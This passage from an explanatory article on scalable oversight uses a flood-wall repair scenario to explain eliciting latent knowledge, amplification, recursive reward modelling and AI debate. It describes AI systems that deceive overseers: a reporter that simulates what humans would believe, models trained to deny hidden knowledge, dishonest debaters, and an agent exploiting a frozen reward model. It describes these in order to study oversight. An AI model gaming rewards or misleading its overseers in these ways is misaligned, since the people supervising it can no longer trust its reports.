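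The last reply shows only that an accurate model could exist, perhaps inside the AI in a form that nobody can read. The paper acknowledges that a model of human behaviour may not be both readable and very accurate. It suggests allowing for a range of behaviour and requiring the proof to hold for all of it. For instance, a flood-wall model could cover both drivers who obey the road closures and drivers who ignore them. Widening the range reduces the number of plans that anyone can prove safe.

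A proof also can't show that the specification is the right one. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes attaching a compact mathematical certificate to an AI agent's important actions, but warns that the certificate doesn't prove that the formal rule reflects the real safety, legal or ethical requirements. If the council's specification doesn't mention ambulances, a plan that blocks the hospital road can still satisfy it.

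*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that current techniques could not give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave. Dalrymple led a programme on this approach, Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA (2025) said in November that it had stopped choosing a team for the programme's machine-learning research because it expected ordinary progress in AI to supply many of the necessary capabilities soon. ARIA had also meant the programme to demonstrate quantitative guarantees in physical settings, but its *Safeguarded AI* page announces a shift towards cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes tools that would let fleets of AI agents produce formally verified artifacts. These methods suit software better than a flood wall because a program already has a precise mathematical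 description.

### When the planner knows something the verifier doesn't

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a specification that the AI must never give advice it believes to be harmful. This would avoid modelling the whole world, but to check it, people would need a reliable way to find out what the AI believes.

In 2016, Paul Christiano described an early version of this difficulty, which he called the informed oversight problem. An overseer can reward an AI properly only if she knows everything the AI knows that bears on its output, and she may not know it even if she is more intelligent than the AI. For example, an AI trained to write original stories might copy an obscure one. The AI only has to remember its source, while a much cleverer reviewer might have to search everything ever written to find it. She could reward the AI properly if she could see from its internal workings where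 the story came from.

In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center turned this into a more specific problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In their example, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. The AI's predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose a sequence whose predicted video shows the diamond in place. But a thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and take the real one. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor may have to represent the theft internally, even though the video shows nothing wrong.

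Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how to train a "reporter", a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The natural method is to collect cases in which people know the answer and reward the reporter for matching it. At least two kinds of reporter would do well: a direct translator, which answers from the information in the predictor's internal state, and a human simulator, which gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe.

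| Case | What happened to the diamond | What a viewer believes | Direct translator's answer | Human simulator's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Still there | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| Theft in view of the camera | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft behind a picture | Gone | Still there | Gone | Still there |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters answer them correctly. If the hidden theft is in the training data, a fooled viewer will label it "still there", so training will penalise the translator for answering correctly. Better cameras and more careful viewers would expose some hidden thefts, but the same problem of choosing between the reporters would remain for any theft that still fooled everyone.

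The same problem can arise with the flood wall. Suppose the planner has worked out that one type of sensor reads normally even when the steel behind it has rusted through. A reporter trained on sections that crews have drilled could learn to report whether the steel has rusted, or to report what an engineer would conclude from the sensor. Both methods give the same answers on the drilled sections unless crews have drilled behind a misleading sensor.

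Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a training method that would work even in the worst case they could imagine. One idea was to penalise slow reporters, in the hope that simulating a person takes more computation than translating. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translating could take more. In early 2022, the centre awarded $274,000 for proposals, none of which solved the problem. Nobody had found a method that could rule out a human simulator, though ordinary training might still not produce one.

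Experimental work since 2025 has made progress on easier versions of the problem. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a female user but denied knowing her gender. An AI auditor then tried to work out the secret. One of the most effective methods was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to answer plain-language questions about another model's internal activity, which is close to building a reporter. The trained model could recover facts that another model had learned through further training, even though its own training had not included models altered in that way.

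In both projects, the researchers knew the hidden fact, so they could mark the answers. This makes the projects good tests of whether a method can get past a model's denials, but weaker evidence about the case in the third row of the table, where the people marking the answers would be wrong too.

### Plans that nobody can write out in full

Even if the planner shares everything it knows today, it may not know what the contractors will find next month. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, argued that for some hard tasks this makes it impossible to write a complete plan in advance. A biologist chooses each experiment in light of the last one, and a surprising result may change how she thinks about the whole problem. To write out her work beforehand, someone would have to think through every result she might get. The planner could instead write "do the experiments and think about the results",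 which is far shorter, but the plan would then rely on someone or something to do that thinking while the work is under way.

Soares compared this with chess, where nobody can list a winning player's moves before the game because they depend on the opponent's replies. He concluded that a planning oracle given a task like this can do one of three things:

- It can fail, by finding no plan or by running out of memory or time.
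- It can return a plan that includes running a reasoner. People then have to make sure that this reasoner is safe, which they can't do just by reading the plan.
- It can ask for observations as they arrive and return one action at a time. Each action may be hard to interpret by itself, and people are now depending on the oracle in much the same way as they would on an agent.

Soares added the caveat that he didn't think it was obvious that every impressive task is like this. He suggested that an enormous amount of fast trial and error might be enough to cure cancer, but he knew of no pivotal act, in Yudkowsky's sense, that looked so easy. Others questioned the chess comparison because a very good book of principles might help a weak player a great deal without listing any moves, though they didn't agree on how much it would help.

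The wall repair is somewhere in between. If each of the 37 sections could be either as expected or worse, there are 2³⁷ possible combinations, or about 137 billion. The plan needs only 37 separate instructions, not a branch for each combination, if the repairs don't affect each other. It can also leave surprises to people, with instructions such as "if the steel has rusted through, stop and call the engineer". The engineer then has to work out what to do, which she can if she has time to think and understands what the crew has found. If the river rises overnight with two sections missing, she may have to choose between an instruction written weeks earlier and whatever the planner recommends then. She can't tell from having approved the original plan whether that recommendation is safe.

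### When questioning one model is enough

The engineer can also question the planner before she decides. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when a person's questions to a single model justify accepting its claim. It adapts the interactive proof, an idea from computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

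The main example is a conference schedule that an AI says has no conflicts. The organiser lists all J requirements that the schedule must meet, picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant records and compares them with the originals. If the schedule has a conflict, each random check has at least a 1/J chance of finding it, whatever the AI tells her.

The rule for accepting the claim works as follows:

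1. The organiser chooses δ, the highest chance of accepting a false claim that she will tolerate, and starts with an evidence score of 1.
2. For each check, she needs q, an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes when she makes no mistakes, and c, a lower limit on the chance that she carries the check out correctly. Together these give a limit of 1 − c(1 − q) on the chance that a false claim passes in practice.
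3. If the check passes, she divides her score by that limit. If it fails, she rejects the claim.
4. She accepts once the score reaches 1/δ. If she runs out of time first, she rejects.

If the claim is false, her score can't rise on average from one check to the next. By a standard theorem, the chance that her score ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, even if the AI adapts its answers to her questions. If the claim is true, each check has some chance that the AI answers adequately and some chance that she checks correctly. The chance that she accepts the claim is at least the product of all these chances.

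Suppose the engineer applies this to the claim that the 987 unlisted sections are sound, with δ at 5%, and a crew drills into randomly chosen sections. If only one section is defective, each check has a 1-in-987 chance of finding it. Even if the checks are never wrong, she would need 2,956 passed checks, so she would do better to inspect every section once. If she only wants to guard against a plan that missed 50 or more defective sections, 58 passed checks are enough.

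Her mistakes matter more when the claim is true. If 2% of her checks go wrong, she needs 59 passed checks instead of 58. But her chance of accepting a completely sound wall could be as low as 0.98⁵⁹, or about 30%, because any one mistake might lead her to reject it.

Several small checks can be more reliable than one large one. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two large tables of numbers. If she does the whole multiplication herself, she gets it right about 94% of the time, so she might accept a false answer about 6% of the time, which is above the 5% target. Five quick random tests, each of which catches a wrong answer at least half the time, reduce this to about 3%. These figures depend on assumptions about how hard each task is for a person. When the researchers halved the assumed difficulty of the full multiplication, it also met the target.

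The simulations used only pairs of language models, with one questioning the other. Answers left unrevised after questioning were more accurate for some pairs but not for others, so the experiments don't show how well a person would do.

The organiser can follow up on anything suspicious, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check instead. If that chance is one half, and she doesn't count on her other questions to catch errors, she needs roughly twice as many rounds as she would if every question were random. Requests for clarification can help her decide where to look, but they don't add to her score.

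The engineer has no complete list of requirements to draw from for the groundwater forecast, and she can't check the planner's answers against records because the forecast is about the future. She can learn a good deal by questioning the planner for days, but she can't use this method to justify accepting the forecast unless she can put a limit on how often a false one would pass her questions.

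## How do amplification and recursive reward modelling build a stronger checker?

The engineer can't question one planner long enough to learn everything she needs to know about the wall. Amplification and recursive reward modelling both strengthen her checking by breaking it into parts. In amplification, copies of an AI model answer small questions and she combines their answers. In recursive reward modelling, developers first train AI assistants on evaluation tasks that people can judge, and those assistants then help her judge something harder.

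### One round of amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed amplification for tasks that are too large for one person to perform or judge, such as designing a transit system. Applied to the flood wall, one round goes like this:

1. The engineer receives a question, such as "Which of sections 1 to 4 are defective?"
2. She splits it into two smaller questions, one about sections 1 and 2 and one about sections 3 and 4.
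3. Two copies of the current model answer one question each.
4. She combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
5. Developers train the model to give her combined answer when it receives the original question by itself.
6. The next round starts with the improved model and larger questions.

At the start the model answers at random, so the engineer begins with single sections, which she can judge by herself, and the model learns to copy her answers. She can then combine two of the model's answers to judge a pair of sections, the model learns to judge pairs, and so on. If every round doubles the number of sections the model can handle, ten rounds take it from one section to 1,024, and she never has to combine more than two answers at a time.

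*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes amplification as repeatedly training a model, M, to imitate Amp(M), which is a person answering questions with M's help. As long as the person with the model does a little better than the model alone, the model has something better to copy.

A person can't take part in millions of rounds, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers. They keep collecting new examples from the person, because the answers she combines change as the main model improves.

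The engineer also uses her values when she combines answers. To compare two transit designs, someone has to decide how to trade delay against money, and no outside measure gives the answer. For the wall, she decides how many weeks of closed streets the town should accept for a lower risk of flooding. The model is meant to learn what she wants while it learns how to achieve it.

The finished model answers large questions directly, which makes it faster, and it may have learned a method quite unlike hers. But its answer comes without the tree of smaller answers that once supported it. To see those, she has to split the question again and give the parts to copies of the model.

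### Five puzzles with known answers

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five puzzles that a computer can solve exactly. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to give an item's position after up to 63 shuffles. One can answer for 40 shuffles by asking where the item is after 20, and then where an item in that position would be after 20 more. In another puzzle, the model had to find the distance between two points in a network.

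A short program did the splitting and combining in place of a person. The model learned to solve all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers, though it needed about twice as much computation per question. It called the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per puzzle, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers.

The experiment showed that a model can improve steadily while learning from answers it helped to produce. The researchers pointed out that it did not test whether people can split real problems, because the program always knew a correct way to split each problem. Accuracy fell a little with each extra level of splitting, since a correct answer at one level depends on several correct answers at the level below.

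### A person consulting copies of herself

If the model imitated the engineer perfectly and the loop went on forever, the result would be HCH, a recursive acronym for the title of Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In HCH, a person answers questions with the help of a machine, and the machine answers exactly as that person would if she had the machine too. The engineer can therefore consult a copy of herself, who can consult another copy, and so on forever. Christiano thought HCH was the best precise definition available of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he also thought it had many problems.

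One requirement is that the questions get smaller. If every copy passes her question on unchanged, nobody does any work. If questions can lead back to themselves, the definition may also allow more than one answer. A reader suggested that HCH might settle on a message that persuades whoever reads it to return the same message. Christiano agreed that bad solutions could exist and said he wouldn't count on a training method to avoid them.

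The same reader asked what a limited version could do, in which ten levels of people each think for one day and ask ten questions. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that, with the right person and a technical extension, it might be roughly enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity. The reader replied that one day isn't even enough to become fluent in calculus. They disagreed about whether a long chain of people can build an understanding that none of them has time to acquire.

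### Errors across 1,024 leaf questions

The engineer could use amplification to make her own list of defective sections and compare it with the planner's. The tree has 1,024 leaf questions at the bottom, each about whether one section is defective. The next level up has 512 questions about pairs of sections, the one above that has 256 about groups of four, and so on up to the tenth level above the leaves, where one question covers the whole wall.

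If each leaf answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the 1,024 is wrong is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. To bring this down to 1%, the model would have to get no more than about one leaf in 100,000 wrong, and every combining step would have to be perfect.

Many of those errors would be false alarms, which would lead only to some unnecessary drilling. The engineer should worry more about defects that the model misses, which an average error rate can hide. Suppose 38 sections are defective, and the model misses 2% of defects but almost never raises a false alarm. It is right about more than 99.9% of all sections, yet there is a 54% chance that it misses at least one of the 38.

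She could put every leaf question to three copies of the model and take the majority answer. If each copy erred independently on 0.1% of the questions, this would cut the chance of at least one wrong majority answer from 64% to about 0.3%. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If all three copies share a tenth of their errors, the chance rises to about 10%.

Evidence from another source does more to correct shared errors. The engineer can send a crew to drill wherever her list disagrees with the planner's, so a defect goes undetected only if both lists miss it. She can also look for contradictions as she combines answers. In the 2018 network puzzle, the program asked for a possible first step along the route, checked that it was connected to the starting point, and reported failure if it wasn't. Similarly, if the model calls a section sound but the sections on both sides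 have cracked, she can go back to the inspection records.

### Training assistants to judge

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) extends training with a reward model to tasks that people can't judge unaided. It again assumes that checking an output is usually easier than producing it. When an output is too technical or too large for a person to judge alone, or its effects take too long to appear, an AI trained earlier on an easier task helps the person judge it.

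For the flood wall, the stages might be:

1. **Train a soil evaluator.** It predicts where groundwater will go after a small excavation. Crews dig, measure the water a week later, and the engineer scores the prediction and its explanation.
2. **Train a cost evaluator.** It estimates the cost of past repairs, and she compares the estimates with the final bills.
3. **Train the planner.** It writes repair plans for many different walls. She judges them with both evaluators' reports in front of her, and her verdicts train the planner's reward model.
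4. **Judge the real plan.** She uses the same two assistants to decide whether to accept the plan for this wall.

Suppose the planner offers two versions of the final plan. The cost evaluator estimates that version A would be 5% cheaper. The soil evaluator puts the chance of flooded cellars at 20% for version A and 3% for version B. Neither report puts a price on a dry cellar, so the engineer still has to decide whether the lower flood risk is worth the extra money. If she chooses B, she is relying on the soil evaluator's figures, so she needs to know how accurately it predicts water movement around excavations this large. It may be less accurate for them than its record on small excavations suggests.

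Leike and colleagues warned that the evaluation must cover every aspect that matters, because training can push any aspect it leaves out in any direction. If nobody evaluates access to the hospital, a plan that closes the hospital road can score as well as one that keeps it open, and can score higher if the closure saves money. They suggested having one AI list the aspects to evaluate and another point out what the list omits. The engineer would then only have to recognise that the hospital road matters, which is easier than thinking of it herself.

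"Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" compares the argument for trusting a series of assistants to mathematical induction. If the first is reliable, and each reliable assistant lets people train a reliable successor, then all of them are reliable. The argument fails if errors grow from one assistant to the next, and the paper leaves open whether they would. If each assistant made 20% more mistakes than the one before, the tenth would make about five times as many as the first. Training several assistants separately, or training some to look for others' mistakes, might keep the errors from growing.

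A planner can also learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model. Leike and colleagues describe an experiment with Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual score in the game collapsed. The engineer would therefore have to keep judging new plans throughout the planner's training and keep testing the soil evaluator on the kinds of excavation the planner has started to propose.

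### Splitting the question or splitting the evaluation

Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modelling as a form of amplification that uses a reward model in place of imitation. The two methods still ask different things of the engineer:

| | Amplification, as tested in 2018 | Recursive reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| What she splits | The question | The evaluation of a finished plan |
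| What the assistants do | Answer smaller questions | Report on particular aspects of the plan |
| Where her judgement enters | When she chooses the smaller questions and combines the answers | When she judges the assistants, and again when she judges the plan |
| What the main model learns | To answer as she would with help | To write plans that she would approve with help |
| What she must know | How to split the question, and how to combine the answers | Which aspects matter, how far to trust each assistant, and how to weigh their reports |

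Amplification requires a way to break the large question into small ones that someone can answer. If the engineer doesn't know which small questions would add up to a groundwater forecast, the model has no good combined answer to imitate. Recursive reward modelling lets the planner use any method, including one the engineer would never have thought of, as long as she can judge the result. That freedom also makes it easier for the planner to find plans that look good to her but aren't.

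Recursive reward modelling works poorly with bare yes-or-no answers. To judge the answer "no other section is defective", a human evaluator would have to do nearly all the work of answering the question herself. Leike and colleagues propose asking for an explanation too, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

Both methods can require very many questions or reports. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, pointed out that a debate can follow a single path through the same tree and doesn't need a person to think of the right smaller questions.

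### Summarising books that the judges haven't read

The OpenAI paper *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) used parts of both methods on a realistic task. A program cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens. A version of the language model GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and chose the better of two outputs, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices.

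The lower summaries helped people judge the higher ones without reading the book. Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours and summarising it took another hour, which together was over 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks.

For the final test, the researchers used 40 popular books published in 2020, after the model's training data ended. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. The best model received a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, but on average its summaries were much worse than the human ones.

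Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than the individual steps did, because errors accumulated from one level of summaries to the next. People had judged each summary only against the text or summaries directly beneath it. If a lower summary wrongly reported that a character had died, a higher one that repeated the mistake counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues thought letting people consult the original book might have helped, but it would have complicated the project, and their models could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time.

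The engineer should therefore be able to open the inspection record behind any summary. A tree makes this practical for isolated facts, because she can trace a doubtful claim to its source.

Splitting the book also removed context. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model summarised it as a marriage proposal. It made mistakes like this even though the researchers gave it summaries of earlier passages.

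Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split a book to summarise it. But a person checking the summary still has to spend half a day reading the book or rely on someone else's account of its parts.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Both methods depend partly on factored cognition, the idea that people can do difficult thinking by dividing it into small tasks and giving each to someone who sees little of the rest. The non-profit research lab Ought (2020) tested this idea on arguments about film reviews, using only people.

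An expert read a review and made a claim about it that was either clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step of the argument but not the review or the other steps. A claim passed only if the judges collectively accepted every step.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. For two-level arguments under the best settings, 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones were accepted, making 34 of 49 verdicts (69%) correct. Rejecting every claim would have been right in 51% of cases. Ought chose these settings after seeing the results, which inflates the 69% figure. Under other settings it reported, accuracy ranged from 55% to 67%. The experiment couldn't show whether two levels worked better than one.

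Judges often disagreed about the same step, and they were poor at noticing missing evidence. In one setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges missed that part of the claim had no support. In another kind of failure, an expert claimed that a film was about high-school activists and quoted the reviewer calling them "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review showed that the activists were adults, but it was hard to find a short quotation that made this clear.

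These judges were untrained and worked on small arguments, so practice and larger trees might improve the results. The failures still matter for the engineer, because she could easily combine favourable answers about soil, cost and concrete without noticing that nobody has answered a question about the hospital.

### Judgements that don't split

Splitting a task into parts can lose evidence that is spread thinly across them. Wu and colleagues gave the example of a novel in which resentment slowly builds up. It may be a main theme of the book, although each hint is too small to appear in a chapter summary. Critics of amplification similarly argue that members of an engineering team need overlapping knowledge, because a problem with one component is sometimes best solved by changing another. A hundred people who each understood one small part might make no progress.

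Suppose 60 neighbouring sections of the flood wall each lean two millimetres towards the river, and a single reading is typically off by three millimetres. At every leaf, the model reports no clear sign of movement, and the engineer combines the 60 answers into "no movement". But if the errors are independent, averaging the 60 readings reduces the typical error to 3/√60, or about 0.4 millimetres. The average lean of two millimetres is then clear, and it could mean that the ground beneath the wall is slipping.

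One reply is to split the question differently, so that the copies report the measured lean instead of a verdict and each combining step averages the measurements. Christiano and colleagues add that a split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do even slightly better than one, the model can learn from their answer and the next round can build on it. The copies also aren't distracted by office politics, and they can work one after another, so that later ones use what earlier ones found.

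This reply works for the leaning wall if somebody suspects that the ground is moving. If the engineer never asks about it, her combined answers will leave it out, and a model trained to imitate them will learn to do the same. Using a more capable model doesn't solve this if its training rewards it only for matching her.

She could instead leave part of the task undivided, giving all the readings to one model and asking it to look for patterns. If it reports that 60 sections lean towards the river, she can check that claim section by section, even though nobody would have found the pattern by looking at sections one at a time. If it reports nothing unusual, she again has to judge how good it is at finding patterns.

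### Combining several weak overseers

More recent work has tried to combine assistants' judgements while a system is in use. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, noted that most methods of scalable oversight offered no formal guarantee and dealt with single answers rather than long sequences of actions. In their method, an AI agent proposes several actions, one of which is a cautious default such as doing nothing. The system then chooses between them as follows:

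1. Each overseer, which can be a weaker model or a simple rule, gives every action a score.
2. The system adds up how far each overseer's score for an action differs from its score for the default. This sum, Δ, is the action's penalty.
3. It chooses the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where U is the agent's own score for the action and λ sets how cautious the system is.
4. Afterwards it observes the harm, ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and changes λ by η(ℓ − α). Here α is the rate of harm that people will tolerate, and η sets the size of the adjustment.

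With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.095 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset the rise from one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm near one in 20. The overseers don't have to agree on the best action, and people don't have to decide in advance how cautious the system should be.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on software repairs, where weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was working against them, and on text-based games in which a player can behave unethically. In both tests, the rate of harm stayed close to the target.

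The engineer could use a penalty like this to combine the soil and cost evaluators' reports, but the guarantee covers only the average over many actions, not a single high-stakes decision like hers. The guarantee also requires a default known to be safe, and leaving 37 defective sections unrepaired isn't one.

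## How does debate let a weaker judge decide?

With amplification, the engineer has to think of the right smaller questions and then rely on all 1,024 answers. In a debate, a second AI, the opponent, looks for a mistake in the planner's work and tries to lead the engineer to it. As the judge, she has to settle only the point on which the two AIs end up disagreeing.

### The rules

The basic game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five steps:

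1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each gives an answer. The answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the debate and decides which of them told her the most that was true and useful.
5. Whatever one debater gains, the other loses. Developers train both to win.

Suppose the judge wants to know where to go on holiday. The first debater answers Alaska, and the second answers Bali because it is warmer. The first points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects would change her mind. If the first debater switches to Hawaii, it loses, because the second only had to show that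 Bali was better than the first's original answer, Alaska.

A debater needs to refute only one of the other's points to win, which keeps debates short. The full case for a destination covers the weather, the beaches, the cost and more, but the debate follows a single line of argument through it. If a debater combines many weak pieces of evidence, it has to say how confident it is in each, so that it loses only for overstating one.

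The hope that debaters will be honest rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater that lies gives its opponent an easy way to win, so both do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a question for experiments. The hope also depends on the debaters being about equally strong, which developers can arrange by having one model play both sides.

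In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people accepted more wrong answers after an AI was trained to be convincing, but that AI had no opponent that gained by exposing it. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters whenever both were honest, but rejected the idea. Nobody has an independent test of honesty, so the two could agree on the same lie and collect the reward.

### Ten halvings to one section

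Suppose that the planner claims 37 sections of the flood wall are defective, but the true number is 38, because section 700 has rusted inside. The opponent disputes the total. The planner must then say how many of the 37 are in each half of the wall. The two counts have to add up to 37, so if the total is wrong, at least one of them is wrong too. The opponent names a half whose count is wrong, the planner splits that count in the same way, and they continue (all figures are invented):

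| Halvings | Sections in dispute | Planner's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–1,024 | 37 | 38 |
| 1 | 513–1,024 | 22 | 23 |
| 2 | 513–768 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 641–768 | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 641–704 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 673–704 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 689–704 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 697–704 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 697–700 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 699–700 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 700 | 0 | 1 |

The engineer never sees the last column. She checks that each pair of counts adds up, then sends a crew to drill into section 700. The crew finds rust, so the planner loses. If the total had been right, the planner could have given correct counts at every step, and the drilling would have confirmed its count for whichever section the opponent chose.

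Drilling at random would probably have missed this defect. The judge finds it through the debate because the opponent knows where it is. An opponent that only suspected the total was wrong wouldn't know which half to name. A dishonest planner can exploit this with an obfuscated argument, whose flaw nobody can locate.

The engineer also has to choose the right claim to debate. If the planner had listed one sound section by mistake and left out one defective one, its total would still be correct, and it should win a debate about the total. She should have the AIs debate the list instead, because that is what the contractors will use. The list is also short enough to write out, so the opponent can name section 700 immediately. Halving is more useful when the full answer is too long to write. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. There are more than 10³⁰ whole numbers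 below 2¹⁰⁰, but after 100 halvings the judge only has to test whether one number is prime.

In debate, unlike in amplification, the judge settles only one leaf question, so she can spend half a day on it instead of ten minutes. But the debaters choose the question. Even with a 0.1% chance of error per section, she would probably misjudge at least one of the 1,024, and a dishonest debater that knows which one can steer the debate to it. Irving and colleagues suggest a majority vote of several judges, but this again does little about mistakes the judges share.

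### Why the last position is enough

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast computer program to find out how much a debate could settle in principle. By itself, the program can solve the problems in P. If one AI proposes a solution and the program checks it, together they can solve the problems in NP. With two debaters, the program can also judge claims like "there is a plan that survives every objection". One AI offers the plan, the other offers its best objection, and the program decides whether the plan survives. The program can judge a still wider range of claims if the debaters can reply to objections and then to each other's replies.

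If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the set of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. Computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP.

The proof is short because it relies on an older theorem. Any PSPACE problem can be turned into a game between two players in which the first can force a win exactly when the answer is "yes", and a fast program can tell from the finished game who won. Go with a limit on the number of turns is an example of such a game. Nobody can examine all possible games, but if both players play perfectly, a single game shows whether the first player could have forced a win. The judge only has to check that the moves were legal and count the score in the final position.

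The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, that the judge is always right at the end, and that the question has a definite answer. Real debaters won't play perfectly. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters who came close would still try to be honest, but called this hope "far from a solid argument". They presented the theorem as an analogy, which suggests that a judge's limited ability need not limit what she can supervise. It doesn't show that any real model can play this well or that people judge well enough.

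### Debaters with limited computing power

If arguing honestly required unlimited computing power, a truthful planner could lose a real debate by running out of time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that avoid this. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest side needs time proportional to T log T, which is only a little more. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. The honest side has the advantage even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

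The simplest version works much like the debate about the list:

1. The planner writes out every step of its work. Where a step depends on human judgement, it predicts what people would say.
2. The opponent names one step that it thinks is wrong.
3. The judge reads that step and the earlier ones it directly uses. If it depends on human judgement, she asks a person.

In the proof, human judgement is an "oracle", a black box that answers questions but whose inner workings can't be seen. The debaters predict its answers themselves, while the judge consults real people, so only her questions take up human time. The proof uses two debaters because human judgement is a black box. A theorem lets a weak verifier check a single powerful AI on any PSPACE problem, but only with a complete mathematical description of the computation, which nobody can write for human judgement.

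People also disagree with each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI planner that reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude those with clear flaws. For one study, the planner claims that three-quarters of people would see a clear flaw. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks many people, and the planner wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

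The same method works for chance events, which simple halving can't handle. Suppose the groundwater forecast simulates the fourteen weeks of repairs hour by hour, and each hour has a 10% chance of rain. A dishonest planner could make every hour dry. The judge would find nothing wrong at the last step, because any single dry hour is plausible. Yet the chance that all 2,352 hours are dry is less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁷. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have each debater supply a random number without seeing the other's, and use both numbers to decide whether it rains. Neither debater can choose the weather as long as the other picks its number at random.

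This version also requires that the result not be too sensitive to individual judgements. If the probability of each answer changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of a final "yes" must change by less than K points, where K is a number that measures the sensitivity. The average of many answers easily meets this condition, but a result that depends on whether an odd number of people answered "yes" does not, because changing a single answer reverses it.

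The number of human judgements grows with K². Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million answers to settle one disputed step. Those constants are loose, and a practical version could use far fewer. The number is fixed only in the sense that it doesn't grow with the length of the work. The proof also guarantees only that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, which may be enough for a training signal. To be 99% sure of the verdict, the council would have to repeat the debate about 130 times and take the majority.

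The judge may not have to read much of each debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, proved that for a calculation by a circuit with a million logic gates, she needs to read at most 23 bits of the debate to reach the right verdict. The result doesn't limit how long she needs to think about what she reads.

### Checking one AI by rewinding it

All these debates assume that at least one debater argues for the right answer. If the planner and the opponent are copies of the same untrustworthy model, the engineer may have no truthful AI on her side. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed that a verifier can sometimes manage with a single AI that may be lying, though their methods gave her much more work than debate does. A few months later, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*,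 reduced that work by using the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its state and go back to it:

1. The planner prepares a complete record of its work, including the answer it claims people would give to each question. It encodes the record so that any two different records differ in many places.
2. The verifier saves the planner's state.
3. She asks for one small piece of the record, restores the saved state, and asks for another piece. The planner doesn't remember her first request, so it can't change its story to fit.
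4. She checks that the pieces are consistent, and compares a random sample of the claimed answers with what people really say.

Rewinding must erase any notes the planner keeps. The final result must also stay the same if a small share of the human answers change. To defend a false result, the planner then has to falsify more than that share, so a modest random sample will probably include a falsified answer.

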